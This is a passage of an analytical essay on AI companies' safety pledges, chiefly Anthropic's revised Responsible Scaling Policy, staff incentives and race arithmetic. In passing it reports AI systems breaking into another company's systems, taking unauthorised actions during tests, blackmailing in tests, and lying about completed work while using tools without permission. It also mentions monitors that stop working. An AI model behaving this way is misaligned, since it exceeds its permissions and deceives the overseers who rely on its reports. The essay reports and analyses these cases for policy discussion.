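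The index is biased towards companies that cooperate with the institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised, and another is whether it took part in the institute's survey. Doing either can raise a company's score without making its models any safer.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Supporters who chose a developer for its promises should check whether it still makes them.

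The index used evidence only up to 3 June, and the two highest-ranked companies had serious incidents soon afterwards. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and kept reasoning that it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Both said their reinforcement learning environments were part of the problem, and both built tools to detect and stop such behaviour.

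These incidents make it hard to believe that either company has solved a problem the other hasn't, though they don't show that the companies are equally dangerous.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about the danger that AI might seize power. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) estimated a double-digit percent chance that AI will destroy humanity's future. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

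He also didn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justified building it with present knowledge. He thought the only possible justification was that somebody else would build it anyway. He joined because he thought working there might be the best way for him to help.

He thought Anthropic was good for the world on balance. A leading company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of their dangers, set an example and push for regulation, and he thought these benefits outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the AI race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he saw two problems with that thought experiment. Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, possibly something more useful, and the company may already have drawn in too many of the people who work on safety. He was also wary of counting on Anthropic to do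 good things that would badly damage its business.

Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, Carlsmith wouldn't have treated that as a decisive reason not to work there. As a first guess, a new employee should expect to strengthen whatever the organisation already does. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, and he knew people at worse companies whose work he thought was right. George the chemist could likewise have argued that he would slow down weapons research from inside the laboratory.

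This makes Carlsmith's case narrower than the argument for backing Anthropic. It depends on what his own job might achieve, and he admitted a doubt about that too, since better instructions won't help much if most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. Anthropic's later experiments are somewhat encouraging, since training on documents about the constitution helped to reduce blackmail in tests. An investor can't use this defence, because an investor's money pays for everything the company does.

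### What the same effort could do elsewhere

Comparing two developers leaves out the option of working to stop them both. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, so they reject the second step of the argument. If the risk were 98 percent with the careful developer in the lead and 99 percent otherwise, raising that developer's chance of leading by five percentage points would lower the risk by only 0.05 points.

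A person who accepts the original figures still has to compare backing the less reckless developer with campaigning for a treaty. If a treaty would cut the overall risk from 17 to 2 percent, the same effort would have to raise the chance of a treaty by about 3.3 percentage points to match the half-point reduction from backing the developer. If competition cancels half of that reduction, 1.7 points would be enough. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but a person who has never tried has no grounds for calling a treaty unrealistic.

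Carlsmith agrees that having some way to restrain AI development is extremely important, but replies that a pause only buys time, which somebody has to use to make AI safe, and that companies can help bring restraint about. In summer 2026, more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Politicians will find it harder to dismiss a warning from the people who build the technology.

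According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*, the company thinks a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. The Future of Life Institute complains that such proposals would take effect only if companies in several countries stopped together, and that they leave open what would start or end a pause and who would decide.

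The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, as Häggström pointed out, and one response is for each developer to act as it wishes all of them would. Carlsmith answers that some developers intend to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't influence them. That is a reasonable defence of not stopping alone, but it doesn't excuse failing to seek agreement with the developers who say they would stop, which now include OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

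Saunders similarly argues that trying diplomacy takes few resources compared with racing, and that people who don't try because they expect to fail guarantee the failure. He also worries that if all the experts work for AI companies, governments and the public will have nobody to tell them whether a company's claims are true. He urges researchers to consider evaluating those claims for them before joining a developer.

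### Pay and loyalty

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which lose value if the company falls behind. A reader of Carlsmith's post argued that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by judging it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest and that it would be most serious in a decision to drop out of the AI race. He took the shares anyway, at least for the time being. He said his reasons weren't all altruistic. They included the money he could give away, but also his own security and freedom and the possibility of raising children.

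An Anthropic employee replied that when he pushed for things that would hurt the company commercially, he never noticed his shares affecting his decisions. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Several readers thought that spending every day among colleagues who believe in the company might distort a person's judgement more than the shares do. A company could remove part of the problem by paying its safety staff the same amount in cash instead of shares, but the staff would still want to keep their jobs and friends.

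In the worked example, a moderate bias is enough to hide the harm. Support removed half a point of risk, but competition added one. An employee who thinks the rivals are 20 points more dangerous than her own company, when the true difference is 10, will believe that support breaks even. If she also slightly underestimates the risk from competition, she will believe that support saves lives.

Saunders suggests that when an action puts others at serious risk, its benefits should perhaps be ten times its harms, in case the calculation is badly wrong. He also suggests that people with no stake in the result check the calculation. At ten to one, a half-point gain would justify no more than 0.05 points of harm from added competition.

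### What backers lend their names to

People who join or defend a developer also make it look more trustworthy. Carlsmith tried to limit this by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic before he started. He needs the company's approval only for writing about his work there, and he said he would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. Few recruits warn publicly that their new employer might contribute to human extinction, so the public will usually take a well-known critic's arrival as approval.

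Backers also lend credibility to the company's lobbying. Saunders criticises Anthropic for persuading California's legislators to remove a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, from SB 1047. The agency would have advised the attorney general on advanced AI, and Saunders thinks a responsible company would have tried to improve it. Anthropic later supported SB 53, so its record on regulation is mixed. A supporter who wants strong laws should speak out when the company opposes one.

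Someone who backs Anthropic only because of extinction risk also backs the rest of what it does, including its military work. The company lost a contract because it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. But the Future of Life Institute records that reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and maintained that the use didn't break the company's rules because a human made the final decision.

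### Who leaves when the reason has gone?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wasn't close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, and historians usually name him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Almost everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Three months later the United States used the bombs on Japan.

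Rotblat's colleagues with similar doubts stayed for different reasons from the one they had joined for. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would end the war with Japan sooner or feared that leaving would damage their careers.

Those who stayed had little say in how the government used the bomb. Leo Szilárd, who had helped start the American effort, organised a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan public terms of surrender before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the project responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

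Saunders draws several rules from this history. People in a race should write down in advance what would make them stop, and have a practical plan for stopping. An AI company could stop without sending everyone home, by switching from building more capable models to making existing ones more reliable. People should also watch for signs that they can no longer live by their principles, such as having information kept from them or seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. If they see such signs, he thinks the safest default is to leave.

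Saunders followed his own advice. At OpenAI, he and others had argued for a commitment not to release models with a high or critical level of risk unless the company could reduce it, and they got one. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders lost trust in the leadership and resigned. The company then asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Departing employees, the people best placed to warn others about OpenAI, risked losing shares worth millions of dollars if they spoke out. The company backed down after the agreements became public.

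An employee of an AI company has a harder time knowing when to leave than Rotblat did. The Manhattan Project's leaders could confirm that Germany had failed to build a bomb, and the war in Europe had an end. A race between companies can go on indefinitely, with a new rival to fear each time an old one falls behind. Carlsmith says he would leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake, and he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if its rivals don't. A reader reasonably asked what the conditions for dropping out are, because Carlsmith's post doesn't specify them.

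A recruit could set conditions for leaving that other people can check. She might leave if independent reviewers no longer rate her employer clearly above the company likely to replace it, if her employer campaigns against a treaty that its main rivals have accepted, or if it stops her from publishing evidence of danger. She should settle these conditions before she can sell her first shares, and share them with someone who doesn't work there.

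## Should a careful developer relax its safeguards when rivals will not match them?

An AI company faces a hard choice when its new model turns out to be dangerous, the safeguards for it aren't ready and less careful rivals are going ahead anyway. Anthropic said in its Responsible Scaling Policy what it would do in that situation, and it has since changed its answer.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and listed the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Other developers wrote similar frameworks, and lawmakers drew on these for California's SB 53 and New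 York's RAISE Act.

The promise had exceptions from the start. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version had a much broader exception in a footnote. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to admit how high the total risk was and press the US government to regulate.

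Anthropic could also change its own rules. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question didn't require that protection. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to a more important threshold, for models that could automate AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

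### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. The danger comes from all developers together. If one pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

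Anthropic therefore split its old policy in two. One part lists what it will do whatever its competitors do, and the other lists what every developer would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic will campaign for the second list but doesn't promise to follow it alone.

The lists differ most for the most capable models. Under the industry-wide recommendations, a developer whose AI can automate research should make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list for such models is mostly activities, such as ambitious security research, logging all critical development work and publishing its findings, and doing all of them would not guarantee a safe model.

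Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades in public but doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at getting past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. That is real progress, but the company chose the goal, expected to meet it and assessed the result itself.

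Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. An appendix sets out three.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
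| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy with similar or less effort | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two promises apply when Anthropic is either far ahead or surrounded by careful rivals, which is when a delay would set it back least. Anthropic has not promised to delay when a close rival has poor safeguards, the case that worries most people. A single reckless competitor cancels the second promise. The first may seldom apply either, since Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

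Safeguards of the third kind do seem to spread. OpenAI and Anthropic built very similar monitoring tools after the rogue agent incidents of summer 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tool alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Such tools burden a developer far less than a delay does.

### What later versions changed

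Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. It called this a clarification, which is fair, since nothing in the February text prevented it from pausing. But the addition gives outsiders little to rely on, because a company can pause without a policy permitting it.

Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, has had the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. In July, however, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must see the reports in full from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200.

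The first two promises in the appendix depend on the definition of "highly capable", which also changed. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive price, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been without AI. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective.

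In July Anthropic narrowed the second test. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the test no longer counts a doubling if the overall rate of progress is steady or slowing. A reasonable argument for the change is that AI might be speeding up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes, in which case progress would not be running out of control. But in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. METR may not have measured progress in the same way, but the figure is close enough to the April threshold for the July change to matter.

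### Is staying in the race worth weaker safeguards?

The collective-action argument shows that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but relaxing safeguards could too. In the earlier example, a careful developer has a 30 percent chance of leading. The risk of disaster is 10 percent if it leads and 20 percent if a rival does, so the overall risk is 17 percent. If the careful developer drops out, the risk rises to 20 percent.

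Now suppose the developer can keep its 30 percent chance only by cutting safeguards until its own risk is 15 percent:

0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 20% = 18.5%

This is better than dropping out. But the developer could also keep its safeguards and accept that it will fall behind. If its chance of leading drops to 20 percent, the overall risk is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%

so keeping the safeguards is slightly better than relaxing them. Relaxing wins only if careful behaviour would cut the developer's chance of leading to below 15 percent. The developer's value to the world is its chance of leading multiplied by how much safer it is than its rivals. Halving its safety advantage is worthwhile only if its chance of leading more than doubles as a result, and a developer that relaxes until it is no safer than the others has gained nothing by staying in.

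Anthropic mostly compares continuing development with pausing it, which leaves out the option of slowing down. A slower developer may still lead, and even if it doesn't, it can study advanced models and publish what it learns. Slowing down may also ease the pressure on its rivals, since danger in the race model was usually lower when there were fewer close competitors.

A better argument for keeping up with rivals is that they could hide their work. Quartz (2026) quoted Anthropic's warning that companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". A developer that slows down because its rivals promised to may learn too late that they broke the promise.

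### Five developers, each pointing at the other four

Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds to what its competitors already impose. It sounds like a sensible measure, because a company can't control anyone else. But suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If any one of the five developers shut down, the total risk would fall to 7.8 percent, so each can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points. Suppose everyone agrees that the total should not exceed 3 percent, but each developer considers two more points tolerable when the world already faces almost 8 percent. All five would then judge their own risk acceptable, even though the total is more than three times the limit. To stay within the limit, each would have to keep its own risk to about 0.6 percent, whatever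 the other four did.

The problem is worse when the dangers overlap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that terrorists will use AI to build a biological weapon if at least one of five capable models lacks safeguards. If all five lack them, each developer's marginal risk is zero, because the terrorists could use another model. By this measure no developer is to blame, yet the danger is still 10 percent. Each of Glover's bandits, by contrast, did a small harm by stealing one bean from every plate.

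When the danger is that people will misuse a model, the excuse that safeguards achieve little if rivals lack them is partly true. If four models are already available without safeguards, adding them to a fifth achieves very little. The excuse is much weaker when the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control. A terrorist who can't use Claude may use a rival's model instead, but Claude could still cause a disaster of its own, however dangerous rival models are. A developer should therefore be much slower to relax controls on what its models do unprompted than controls on what users can ask of them.

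The calculation also depends on rivals not reacting. Suppose one reckless developer imposes a 2 percent risk and four careful ones impose half a percent each, for a total of about 4 percent. One of the four cites the reckless developer and relaxes its safeguards, raising its own risk to 2 percent, and counts the added risk as 1.5 points. If the other three then cite both developers and do the same, the total reaches about 10 percent, and the first decision to relax has added six points.

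Several frameworks leave room for one developer's weak safeguards to lead others to relax theirs or not adopt them. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them. Under a framework Meta published that month, a model counts as critically dangerous only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a second model with the same dangerous ability might not count.

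OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these, because it requires a public announcement and sets a minimum, however low. But it tests how much one developer's change adds to overall risk, so in the terrorism example every developer after the first would pass. Google DeepMind's wording is looser, because it doesn't require any particular rival to have done anything.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Each of the five developers could call the other four's risks unavoidable, even though the five together could avoid them all. If Anthropic relies on this argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to promote regulation. The board and the Trust must both approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and one other officer decide.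 Anthropic also promises to disclose when it thinks a model's absolute risk is high. Unlike most frameworks, these rules make the problem visible, but they set no level of total risk at which Anthropic would stop.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argued for the new version of the company's policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that the company was committing to pause even if no one else did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

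Karnofsky thought the old policy gave Anthropic bad incentives. If declaring a model dangerous would force a pause that the company's leaders thought pointless or harmful, the people judging the model had a reason to find it safe and to stretch the definition of an adequate safeguard. Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.6 shows how much room for judgement there was.

His other argument was political. He had hoped that voluntary commitments would build agreement on when AI development should pause, and that governments would then turn that agreement into law. But political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he wanted. He thought this was an even bigger setback for people who had campaigned for an immediate pause, and he feared that asking for too much could backfire.

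Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He had been asking them about what he saw as an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities. They answered that, whatever people had inferred from vague remarks, the policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. He had no complaint about Karnofsky's own statements, which had mentioned escape clauses for years. But he wrote that if the commitment had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have said so plainly.

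Habryka also thought other people had relied on the policy. Around 2023, people worried about AI disagreed over whether to campaign directly for limits on training or to develop tests and conditional commitments. He estimated that roughly 60 percent of the field's talent and money went into the second plan. Others thought he was overstating it, and a METR employee disputed how many experienced researchers her organisation had drawn away from other safety work. Another critic wrote that people had based career decisions on the promise to pause. Karnofsky didn't rule this out, but had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had changed plans as a result.

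Habryka has the stronger argument on the first point. A reader of the 2023 policy would have expected Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell short, and staff apparently encouraged that reading. The 2024 footnote is a partial defence, but it covered a situation that, by the company's own account, had not arisen when it dropped the promise. It is harder to say how much damage came from relying on the promise, because nobody has shown how many people would have worked on something else or whether their other plan would have succeeded.

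Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when the company made those commitments. Another critic raised a conflict of interest, since Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and their family stood to gain enormously when the company sold shares. That is a reason to have people with nothing to gain check the judgement, though it doesn't refute anything Karnofsky wrote.

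GovAI's researchers reacted negatively to the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it, but they still feared that other developers would imitate its weaker commitments. Anthropic's own account of how it influences rivals supports that fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices because recruits value them, rivals may also drop a practice when Anthropic shows that recruits will come without it.

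### Was the political will really missing?

One reader replied to Karnofsky that the head of a leading developer can create some political will by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable, and that Amodei had spent years saying roughly the opposite. The reader thought that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up measures needed for human survival, the company should be saying so loudly and publicly.

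Anthropic did become more outspoken. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation under which governments would block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he and Sam Altman joined calls for a slower pace. An Anthropic researcher who had defended the old policy wrote in February that regulation based on such commitments had become extremely unlikely, but the November elections made a testing law much more likely. The political judgement behind version 3.0 already looks out of date, so Anthropic has reason to reconsider the promise it gave up.

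Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged a leaked draft of a bill Anthropic had written to be not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic justifies weaker safeguards partly by its efforts to get better laws, that justification depends partly on the quality of the laws it asks for.

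### What is a promise worth if its maker can rewrite it?

Habryka went a little too far in arguing that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. A promise that its maker can rewrite still sets a deadline for the staff who have to prepare the safeguards, and Anthropic considers this one of the old policy's successes. Rewriting the promise also has consequences for the company. Anthropic had to announce the change and defend it for weeks, and it lost some people's trust.

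A promise to pause constrains a developer only if breaking it would have serious enough consequences when the time comes to pause. The promise is most useful when pausing would be very expensive, which is also when the developer has the strongest reason to rewrite it. Outsiders who heard Anthropic's promise in 2023 needed to consider that the company's leaders would change the policy if they came to think pausing was a mistake, as they did.

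Anthropic could make its promises harder to weaken without making them permanent. Its board now approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It could instead require the Trust's consent to any weakening, or wait six months before a weaker version applied, though SB 53 requires no such wait. The wait would prevent the company from lowering a standard just as a new model was about to fall short of it, and would give competitors and governments time to respond.

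Such a delay could leave Anthropic stuck with a bad rule for half a year, which might matter a great deal in a fast race. But if the company is unwilling to accept that risk, it would be more honest to publish its policy as a statement of current intentions, which is roughly what version 3.0 does for the most dangerous models.

### What would a pause have told people?

Proponents of the collective-action argument count what a developer loses by pausing but give little weight to what others would learn from the pause. Legislators often hear warnings from AI companies and may suspect that the warnings are advertising. A warning is harder to dismiss when the company gives up billions of dollars in revenue by pausing.

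Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that current AI development is extremely dangerous. If companies are only 1.2 times as likely to issue a warning when the danger is severe as when it is small, hearing one raises her estimate to 23 percent. If they are five times as likely to undertake a long and expensive pause when the danger is severe, seeing one raises it to 56 percent. Habryka had supported a short pause mainly for a related reason. He thought it would achieve little by itself but would make later pauses more likely.

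A pause can also be hard to interpret. In the short story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, Anthropic pauses and its chief executive won't explain why. One anonymous source says the new model follows its constitution only on the surface, and another says the weaker models meant to monitor it no longer work. The reporters can confirm neither account. Real senators would have the same difficulty, and some would guess that the company had run short of money or computing power.

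The old policy would have helped here. If Anthropic had published a threshold and promised to stop there, everyone would have known from a pause that a model had crossed it and that the safeguards weren't ready. When the company pauses at its own discretion, it has to explain why, and people have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

### OpenAI shelves a model

In June 2026 OpenAI argued that governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even so, in September it cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release over safety.

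Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. In other respects it was better than earlier models, especially at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI therefore gave up a stronger product, though no law or rival's example required it to.

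OpenAI's sacrifice in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably modest. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, so customers already had several new models to buy. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its next flagship model came out at most two months later than planned. That month OpenAI also said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so the full sacrifice may be larger than one cancelled launch.

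Safety and profit also favored much the same decision. A business won't want an assistant that uses its accounts without permission and then gives a false report of what it did. The case would be a better test if customers had loved the model and only the safety team had objected, as might happen with a model that was pleasant to use but could help someone build a weapon.

OpenAI held back one release but did not pause its research. It said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and it expected those models to be even more capable. Jain said the company wanted its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", but cancelling a launch protects only against dangers that arise after release. A model could still escape control during internal testing.

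The decision is evidence against the claim that no developer can hold back alone without falling behind. OpenAI was one of the leaders in an extremely close race, fell short of its own standard, accepted a delay and stayed among the leaders. This suggests that a developer can delay by a month or two and keep its position. It is weak evidence about a delay of a year, which might be necessary for safety research if the problems turn out to be deep.

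### Anthropic slows down without having promised to

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that staff freed by the delay helped find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

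Nothing in the three scenarios appears to have required this delay. Critics of version 3.0 had feared that Anthropic would never pause once it stopped promising to, which was too pessimistic. Supporters can say that the company judged the situation better than a fixed rule would have. But the company chose to delay and chose for how long, so this doesn't show what it would do if its safeguards needed two years.

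Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's prices are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that shareholders punish every delay.

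Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable successors, so that each model doesn't immediately speed up work on the next. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, so his company's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he thought right. He said Anthropic might lengthen it over time. Anthropic could promise now to move to 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same. It would lose nothing if they refused, and the promise would show whether their refusal was really the obstacle.
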